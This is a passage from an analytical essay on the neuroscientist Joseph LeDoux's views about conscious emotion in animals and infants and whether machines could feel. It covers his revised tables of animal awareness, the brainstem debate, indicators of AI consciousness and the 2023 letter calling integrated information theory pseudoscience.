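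LeDoux thinks human-like consciousness arose much later, in our own lineage. In a 2019 Nautilus interview, *Human Emotions Are Personal Narratives*, he traces threat responses to the beginning of life but calls conscious emotion unique to our species. He thinks emotions grew out of other abilities, including language, complex reasoning and imagining oneself in the past or future. He compares this to feathers, which first kept animals warm and later let them fly.

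LeDoux also gives an anatomical reason. In an extract from the 2019 book, he writes that the human frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, has circuits that no other animal has. Studies connect this region with self-awareness.

### What different animals might experience

LeDoux has written that he is "perfectly comfortable" saying that some animals likely have conscious experiences, but he thinks that nobody can prove it and that whatever they experience differs from human experience. He was blunter with the Nautilus interviewer, who asked whether animals have the sense of self that would let them know an experience is theirs. He answered "No", though he had just said that the best researchers in the field don't know.

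In "What emotions might be like in other animals" (2021), LeDoux proposed a way to make better guesses about animals' awareness. Researchers cannot measure that awareness, but they can test for the kinds of memory that accompany Tulving's three kinds of consciousness in people, and check whether the animal has the brain areas involved. For example, a bird may remember what happened, where and when, but nobody knows whether it is aware that the event happened to itself, so researchers call this memory "episodic-like". LeDoux compares such results to reaching the finish line of consciousness without crossing it.

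He extended the proposal later in 2021 and revised it in 2025. The table shows what he thinks each group might experience, given its brain.

| Animals | Brain areas he relies on | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early vertebrates | A primitive counterpart of the hippocampus | Very simple anoetic consciousness | Not included |
| Mammals other than primates | Hippocampal and medial prefrontal areas | Anoetic and some nonverbal noetic | Anoetic |
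| Primates other than humans | The same areas plus lateral prefrontal cortex | Anoetic and richer nonverbal noetic | Anoetic and nonverbal noetic |
| Humans | The same areas plus a developed frontal pole, with language | All three kinds | All three kinds |

The 2025 version is more cautious. A rat might still have the tacit, anoetic kind of experience, but LeDoux no longer suggests that it might be consciously aware of facts. He also goes no further than mammals, because human consciousness is a poorer guide to animals less closely related to us.

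LeDoux separates humans from apes less clearly. In the 2019 interview, he said that some apes have a tiny version of the frontal pole. In 2025 he wrote that the prefrontal cortex expanded in humans and the other great apes, and that other primates lack the lateral frontal pole. If that region supports self-awareness, his anatomical argument gives less reason to deny self-awareness to chimpanzees than to monkeys.

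### Conscious but not afraid

These proposals did not change his definition of emotion. In 2017 LeDoux and Brown already allowed that animals might have noetic awareness, but they thought an emotion also requires awareness of oneself. The review *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation to Improve Emotional State* reports the same requirement in its summary of the 2021 article. On this definition, a monkey could be consciously aware that a snake is dangerous without being afraid of it.

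LeDoux's account of animal consciousness became more detailed in 2021 and narrower in 2025. He also seems to use the word "emotion" more broadly when he writes about animals than his 2017 definition allows. Under that definition, an experience without self-awareness might be pleasant or unpleasant, but it would not be an emotion. Yet the title of the 2021 article suggests that other animals may have emotions, and its sequel discusses the "conscious emotional states" that other mammals might be able to form.

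*The Affective Core of the Self* (2017), a commentary on related work, argues that LeDoux and Brown "go too far" in requiring an abstract representation of the self. It describes basic emotions as impulses to approach or avoid things, and says they need only an implicit sense of self. LeDoux's own work strengthens this objection. He thinks anoetic consciousness lets people know, without thinking about it, that their bodies and mental states are their own. If other mammals have anoetic consciousness, they may have a simple sense of self too, and he needs to explain why that is not enough for a simple emotion.

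### Arguing from relatives, and from infants

The primatologist Frans de Waal argues that when closely related species behave alike, the mental processes behind their behaviour are probably alike. LeDoux answers that people do many complex things nonconsciously, so a chimpanzee could too. He thinks an experiment has to show that consciousness produced the particular behaviour, not just that the animal can be conscious. In people, researchers can compare what someone says with what she does. She can name an apple she is aware of, or reach for it, but she can respond only nonverbally to something she is not aware of. Animals respond nonverbally in both cases, so researchers cannot use this comparison to tell whether an animal is aware of something.

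This answer counters a quick inference from behaviour, but de Waal can also appeal to shared ancestry. LeDoux is confident that other people are conscious because their brains are like his. A chimpanzee's brain is also much like his, so the same reasoning gives some support to the view that chimpanzees are conscious. LeDoux partly accepts this, since he says the case gets harder for species more distantly related to us.

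De Waal has moved towards LeDoux as well. *My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear* (2022), which he co-wrote, sides with Panksepp and sees no reason to assume that humans and animals have different experiences where they share neural mechanisms. But it also treats feelings as private states that remain mostly inaccessible to science. Like Scarantino, de Waal and his colleagues separate emotions from feelings, so they can study an animal's emotions without proving that it feels anything.

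Human infants are a harder case for LeDoux, because they cannot report their experiences either. He thinks infants may well have some kind of experience, but that claims about them, like claims about animals, often rest more on intuition than on data. This is consistent, because he considers verbal report the best way to detect consciousness but not a requirement for having it. His theory of emotion has a stranger implication. If fear requires a self-schema that children build from experience, a newborn could be in distress without yet being able to feel afraid.

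LeDoux thinks people should err on the side of caution in how they treat animals, without waiting for proof that animals are conscious. He also agrees with the animal-welfare scientist Marian Stamp Dawkins that basing the case for animal welfare on evidence of consciousness weakens that case, because the evidence is so hard to get.

### The renewed case for the brainstem

Panksepp's side has gained support. Cottier (2026), in *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?*, reports that most theorists have long placed consciousness in the cortex, but a growing number take the subcortex seriously. Nearly all agree that a healthy person's consciousness depends on both, but they disagree about whether the subcortex only powers the cortex or can sustain basic consciousness by itself.

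Damasio said in Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026) that he has grown more confident because every patient he studied with a complete loss of consciousness had brainstem damage. He says large cortical injuries impair consciousness but do not abolish it in the same way. This shows that people need the brainstem to be conscious, but not that the brainstem is enough, because damaging it would have the same effect if its role were only to keep the cortex active.

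In 2026 the neuroscientists Marshall Devor and Mark Baron proposed that the bare sense of being present arises in the brainstem. Dolan (2026) explains in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness* that they rely partly on evidence about pain. When researchers stimulate the cortex, people may see flashes or hear noises, but they rarely feel pain. One patient still felt pain despite extensive damage to the areas that most researchers think process it. The evidence from pain is better than the evidence from brainstem damage, though pain might depend on a pattern of cortical activity that an electrode cannot reproduce.

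Devor and Baron also cite children with hydranencephaly, born missing much or all of their cortex. According to Starr's *We May Have Been Looking For The Origin of Consciousness* (2026), these children may respond to familiar people, show preferences and react as if in joy or pain. *When does consciousness arise?* (2026) takes such behaviour as support for the view that feelings can arise in the brainstem. It argues that the brain structures for sentience probably work by the third trimester of pregnancy, so doctors should act on the possibility that fetuses and newborns feel pain.

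When the neuroscientist Björn Merker made an earlier version of this argument, LeDoux replied that such behaviour shows only that someone is awake and responsive, not that they are aware of their own mental states. In 2021 he allowed that Merker might have meant something like anoetic consciousness. But in 2025 he disagreed with Panksepp, who thought subcortical circuits were enough to produce it. LeDoux thinks medial areas of the cortex must re-represent those circuits' activity.

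Rats without a neocortex may not settle this dispute, because LeDoux's medial areas include the hippocampal formation, an older part of the cortex that such rats may keep. Children with hydranencephaly would be a better test if they lacked these areas, but they cannot report what they feel. Adults who can speak are more promising subjects. If LeDoux is right, damage to their medial cortex should weaken tacit feelings, such as the sense that one's body is one's own. He acknowledges that researchers have barely studied how the human brain produces such feelings.

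## Whether machines could feel, and how anyone could tell

LeDoux takes animals' possible experiences seriously partly because animals share ancestors and much of their brain structure with people, which computers do not. In an interview for Funk's *How does the brain process emotions and music?* (2024), he said that four billion years of "biological accidents" had created everything about life, including consciousness. He added that what goes on inside each cell lets it connect with everything else, and lets the information that cells exchange "be understood". The same passage appears in The Creative Process' *Exploring Consciousness, AI & Creativity with Joseph LeDoux*, but he does not mention computers in it.

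The neuroscientist Liad Mudrik attributes a firmer view to LeDoux in her Nature review of *The Four Realms of Existence* and books by the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the geneticist Kevin Mitchell. According to a summary in Science And Sciencibility's *Consciousness is still a mystery* (2023), LeDoux and Dennett both argue that only biological beings can be conscious. Mitchell thinks an artificial system might become conscious by following the path that evolution took, with a body, senses, actions, some motivation and an ability to learn.

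LeDoux told Cashin-Garbutt (2023), in *Exploring the four realms of existence*, that he isn't trying to solve the problem of consciousness, because he doesn't think researchers are ready to. In the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2025), he writes that no physical property unequivocally identifies which organisms are conscious.

### The argument from living cells

LeDoux does not set out his doubt about machines in steps, but his remarks suggest this argument:

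1. In every known case, consciousness depends on cognition, cognition depends on a nervous system, and a nervous system depends on living cells.
2. Evolution gave these cells inner workings that let them make sense of the information they exchange.
3. Computers have no living cells.
4. Computers are therefore not conscious, and cannot feel fear or anything else.

The conclusion assumes that only living cells can do what they do for consciousness. LeDoux's own scheme makes this hard to assume. He describes all four realms, including the cognitive one, as biological "deep down", yet computers, which have no living cells, now plan, reason and prove theorems. So cognition does not need living cells, even though it evolved in them, and LeDoux has to explain why consciousness is different. His remark about cells points towards an explanation, but he does not say which process inside the cell matters.

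The appeal to evolution has a similar gap. It explains how brains became conscious, but if someone built an exact copy of a living brain, the copy would have no evolutionary history, and it would be odd to conclude that it felt nothing.

Saad, in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, recommends asking how each kind of evidence bears on whether consciousness requires biology. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, has said more than LeDoux about what the biological requirement might be. According to MIT Technology Review's *Minds of machines* (2023), Seth thinks biology matters because every creature known to be conscious breaks down organic molecules for energy, keeps its internal environment stable and processes information through neurons, and any of these might be necessary. He therefore worries more about clumps of neural tissue grown in a dish than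 about AI, though he admits that he "may well be wrong".

LeDoux cannot easily use this argument, because he gives the body a smaller role. In a passage from *The Four Realms* that Lundh quotes, LeDoux rejects the idea that the mind is embodied and says that the body is "embrained". He means that the body affects the mind through the brain's representations of it. A robot could also represent its body, so this view makes it harder to say what a machine would be missing.

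### What his theory would ask of a machine

Without the premise about living cells, LeDoux's theory of emotion would allow a machine to have feelings. In their 2017 paper, LeDoux and Brown argue that an emotion requires a representation of the situation, memories that give it meaning, a self-schema and a further representation of the whole. They place these in particular parts of the human cortex but describe them by their functions. They also accept that fear can occur without the amygdala, so a machine would not need a counterpart to it. This is an inference from the theory, not a position LeDoux has taken.

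LeDoux thinks people need the word "fear" to feel fear. A language model seems to meet this condition better than a rat does, since it has the word and countless descriptions of frightened people. But a person uses her fear schema to interpret what is happening to her. To feel fear, a machine would have to use text about other people's fear to interpret its own situation, and then represent that interpretation in the right way.

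LeDoux could also say that a machine lacks anoetic consciousness, which he thinks makes the other kinds feel like something. He thinks the tacit sense of owning one's body and mind comes from a lifetime of acquaintance with them. But he also links anoetic consciousness to procedural memory and to a simple, implicit monitoring of mental states. These too are kinds of processing, so he would again need the premise about living cells to explain why a machine could not have them.

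Lau, LeDoux's frequent co-author, has been more open to conscious machines. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) calls Lau perhaps the leading scientific defender of higher-order theory and notes that he co-wrote a 2017 article on how some changes might make self-driving cars conscious.

### Indicators from higher-order theories

Butlin, Long and colleagues have turned theories of consciousness into checklists for AI systems. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2026), they continue work they began in a 2023 report. They look inside an AI system for indicators, which are features that a theory treats as important for consciousness. If the theory is right, a system with more of its indicators is more likely to be conscious.

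Four of the 14 indicators in the 2023 report come from higher-order theories, and they draw heavily on Lau's idea that the brain monitors whether its own signals are real. The first is a perceptual system that can generate its own content or has noisy signals, which gives the system something to monitor. The second is a mechanism that separates reliable perceptions from noise. The third is that the system forms general beliefs, acts on them, and revises them in response to its monitoring. The fourth is that it encodes what it perceives so that similar things have similar codes. LeDoux and Lau use similarity in much the same way to explain why red looks more like orange than like blue.

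MIT Technology Review reported in 2023 that language models such as Google's LaMDA did not appear to have any of the report's markers. But the team saw no major technical obstacle to building systems that would score well, so the low score it gave the models of 2023 is weak evidence about later ones.

LeDoux has two reasons not to accept a high score as evidence of a feeling machine. None of the four indicators requires a self-schema or personal memories, so a machine could have them all and still have no emotion by his definition. The team also adopted the working hypothesis that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, which anyone who thinks consciousness needs living cells will reject.

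Robert Long, one of the team's leaders, argues that people can usually guess what an animal wants because animals want roughly what people want. He says it is much harder to know what would please or distress an AI system, even if it were conscious.

### What ten experts were asked, and what chatbots say

For *Consciousness beyond the human case* (LeDoux, Birch and colleagues, 2023), LeDoux and the philosopher Jonathan Birch put questions to ten experts. According to LSE, the main question was what the search for consciousness in AI can learn from the science of animal consciousness, and vice versa. The experts were Lau, Seth, Megan Peters, Chris Frith, Susan Schneider, Kristin Andrews, Nathaniel Daw, Nicky Clayton, Marie Vandekerckhove and Thomas Suddendorf. Each gave their own view, so the article is not evidence of a consensus or of LeDoux's own opinion.

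The contributors disagree about where to look for signs of consciousness. Seth looks to biology, while Schneider and the physicist Edwin Turner have devised a test based on language. Developers keep all information about consciousness out of an AI system's training, then ask it about dreams, an afterlife or a film in which a mother and daughter swap bodies. If it understands these ideas, it may have learned about consciousness from its own experience. Current chatbots cannot take the test, because their training data already covers these ideas. Failing is only weak evidence that a system lacks consciousness, since an infant or a dog would also fail. Schneider also told MIT Technology Review that AI might become more intelligent by doing without consciousness, because conscious processes such as short-term memory can hold so little.

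LeDoux's work gives another reason to be careful with what chatbots say. If the preconscious model can produce whole sentences, as he thinks, fluent speech is weak evidence of consciousness even in a person. People also attribute minds very readily. Lundh recalls an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which people watching simple shapes move around a screen saw them as characters with feelings and intentions. He compares this tendency to what Birch calls the "persisting interlocutor illusion", the impression that a companion is present throughout a conversation with a chatbot.

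This matters for LeDoux because he relies on two kinds of evidence for consciousness, verbal report and similarity to the human brain. Chimpanzees and chatbots each provide only one kind, since chimpanzees cannot give verbal reports and chatbots have no brain. He gives more weight to brain similarity in these cases, which is reasonable if the chatbot learned its reports from people. It would be less reasonable for a machine that had passed a test like Schneider's.

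### Integrated information theory and the 2023 letter

Integrated information theory (IIT) offers a way to judge whether a machine is conscious without relying on what it says. Its founder, Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with the integrated information in a system's physical causal structure. Roughly, this is how much the present state of the whole system constrains its past and future beyond what its parts would do separately. A system scores highly if its parts influence one another so much that splitting it would destroy much of its integrated information.

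According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness depends on the hardware, not the program. A computer could simulate every neuron in a brain and still not be conscious, because its chips would not affect one another as the neurons do. MIT Technology Review therefore reports that, according to IIT, conventional computers can never be conscious. But Schwitzgebel writes that, under the theory, some AI systems already have a little consciousness and engineers could build systems with as much as they liked. The two accounts conflict about present systems, but under either one, a machine with a different kind of chip could in principle be conscious.

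In June 2023, a large team presented results from the experiment with faces and letters that Block later discussed. They did so at the annual meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, whose president that year was LeDoux. Supporters of IIT had designed the experiment with supporters of global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to its specialised parts. The results did not entirely favour either theory.

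Press coverage nevertheless described IIT as a leading theory that had passed a serious test. In September, LeDoux was one of 124 people who signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They argued that the experiment had tested side predictions rather than the core of the theory. They also objected to the theory's implications, such as the idea that an inactive grid of logic gates could be conscious, and warned that the theory might influence decisions about coma patients, abortion and AI.

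The philosopher David Chalmers replied that IIT has many problems, but that calling it "pseudoscience" was out of proportion and would harm the whole field. In November, Gomez-Marin (2023) responded with *The Consciousness of Neuroscience*, a commentary on dogmatism and falsifiability with a section called "Rage against Panpsychism". Panpsychism is the view that consciousness exists throughout the universe.

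The critics made their case more carefully in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and colleagues, 2025), arguing that nobody could test IIT's core claims even in principle. LeDoux joined this commentary too, as one of nearly a hundred members of the group IIT-Concerned. Tononi and his colleagues replied in the same journal, *Nature Neuroscience*, describing a clash between a paradigm that starts from experience and one that starts from the functions a system performs. Seth and Gomez-Marin also responded there, calling for a science of consciousness "beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness".

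LeDoux told Horgan in June 2026 that people had signed the letter for different reasons, partly because they understood "pseudoscience" differently. He thought most had objected to the claim that IIT was the only serious theory, and to the way its proponents had taken such claims to the press. His own main concern was panpsychism. He said that scientists who adopt it are "spitting distance from pantheism", though he doesn't object to either idea outside science.

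The complaints about publicity concern how scientists behaved and do not show that IIT is false. The worry about panpsychism is more relevant to the theory, but a resemblance to pantheism is not an argument against it. IIT also does not imply that everything is conscious, since it excludes ordinary computers. The charge that nobody can test IIT is stronger, but LeDoux has to be careful with it, because nobody knows how to test whether consciousness needs living cells either. Such a test would require an independent way to tell whether a machine has experiences.

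Rejecting IIT and doubting that machines feel are independent positions. Tononi and LeDoux both doubt that AI is conscious, but Tononi defends IIT and LeDoux rejects it. Yoshua Bengio, Stephen Fleming, Matthias Michel and Megan Peters belong to IIT-Concerned, yet they helped Butlin and Long develop indicators of consciousness in AI.

### Why the usual experiments cannot settle it

In May 2026, LeDoux extended his criticism beyond IIT in *The Ethical Impasse of Current Consciousness Science*, published in *Neuron* with Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel, Jun Seo Hwang and Lau. According to AlphaGalileo's *Can AI Really Be Conscious?*, the four ask whether the usual experiments measure consciousness at all, and do not try to decide whether AI systems, animals or fetuses are conscious.

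One of these experiments uses masking to hide a picture. Another uses binocular rivalry, in which each eye looks at a different picture. The viewer sees one picture for a while and then the other, although neither picture changes. Researchers compare her brain activity when she sees a picture with that when she does not, and treat the difference as a marker of consciousness.

But when a viewer stops seeing a picture, the brain also processes it less, and may no longer work out what kind of object it shows, for example. The difference in activity could therefore come from the processing and not the experience. An AI system processes a great deal of information, so it could show the same marker without experiencing anything.

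LeDoux and his three co-authors recommend studying conditions that separate the two, such as blindsight and hemispatial neglect. The Debrief's *Can AI Be Conscious?* explains that patients with hemispatial neglect fail to notice one side of what is in front of them but still have basic perception there. Lau's 2006 experiment with Passingham had a similar aim. The four also warn that strong claims with weak support led to a backlash a century ago, when behaviourism drove consciousness out of psychology.

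This criticism also limits LeDoux's own denial. If a marker tracks only information processing, neither its presence nor its absence shows whether a machine is conscious. LeDoux bases his doubt on biology rather than on these markers, so he is not contradicting himself. But the experiments cannot support his doubt any more than they can support the view that chatbots are conscious.

Better experiments on people would solve only part of the problem. If studies of blindsight showed that visual experience requires a particular kind of re-representation, engineers might build a machine that does the same thing, but researchers would still disagree about whether experience also requires living cells. Similarly, doctors can send a magnetic pulse into an unresponsive patient's brain and judge from the response whether the patient is conscious, but MIT Technology Review points out that a language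 model has no brain to stimulate. Researchers would need to know why the brain's response goes with consciousness before they could look for its equivalent in a machine.

### LeDoux and the dispute of late 2026

Some researchers who disagree with LeDoux about the brain support his conclusion about machines. In *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) argue that intelligence alone does not produce experience, challenge the idea that the right computations are enough, and appeal to theories on which consciousness depends on what a system is made of. They conclude that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious and that researchers should assume by default that it is not. Block holds the first-order theory that LeDoux rejects, and Tononi founded the theory that LeDoux called pseudoscience.

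LeDoux separates intelligence from consciousness. On the Blog of the APA, he divides the control of behaviour into three systems: one for reflexes, instincts and habits, one for goal-directed behaviour that uses cognition without consciousness, and one for conscious, deliberate action. A machine that plans well could be using only nonconscious cognition, so its planning would not show that it feels anything.

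Fleming, a neuroscientist who studies how people monitor their own minds, disagrees with the Nature article. In *Unconscious by default?* (Fleming, 2026), he objects that Seth, Block and Tononi define intelligence as "doing, or performing functions". Anything researchers can measure in an AI system then counts as intelligence, however closely it resembles consciousness in people, so no experiment could provide evidence that a machine is conscious. Fleming points out that research on human consciousness has advanced by studying functions such as self-monitoring and agency, and he thinks researchers can study these in machines too.

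This objection does less damage to LeDoux than Fleming's remarks on biology, because LeDoux's theory already gives self-monitoring a central role. Fleming finds it arbitrary to suppose that consciousness depends on overlooked features of living things while planning and imagination do not. He adds that if researchers did find a biological process that consciousness needs, engineers might one day reproduce it in silicon. To rule out machines with feelings, LeDoux would have to identify a process that engineers could not reproduce.
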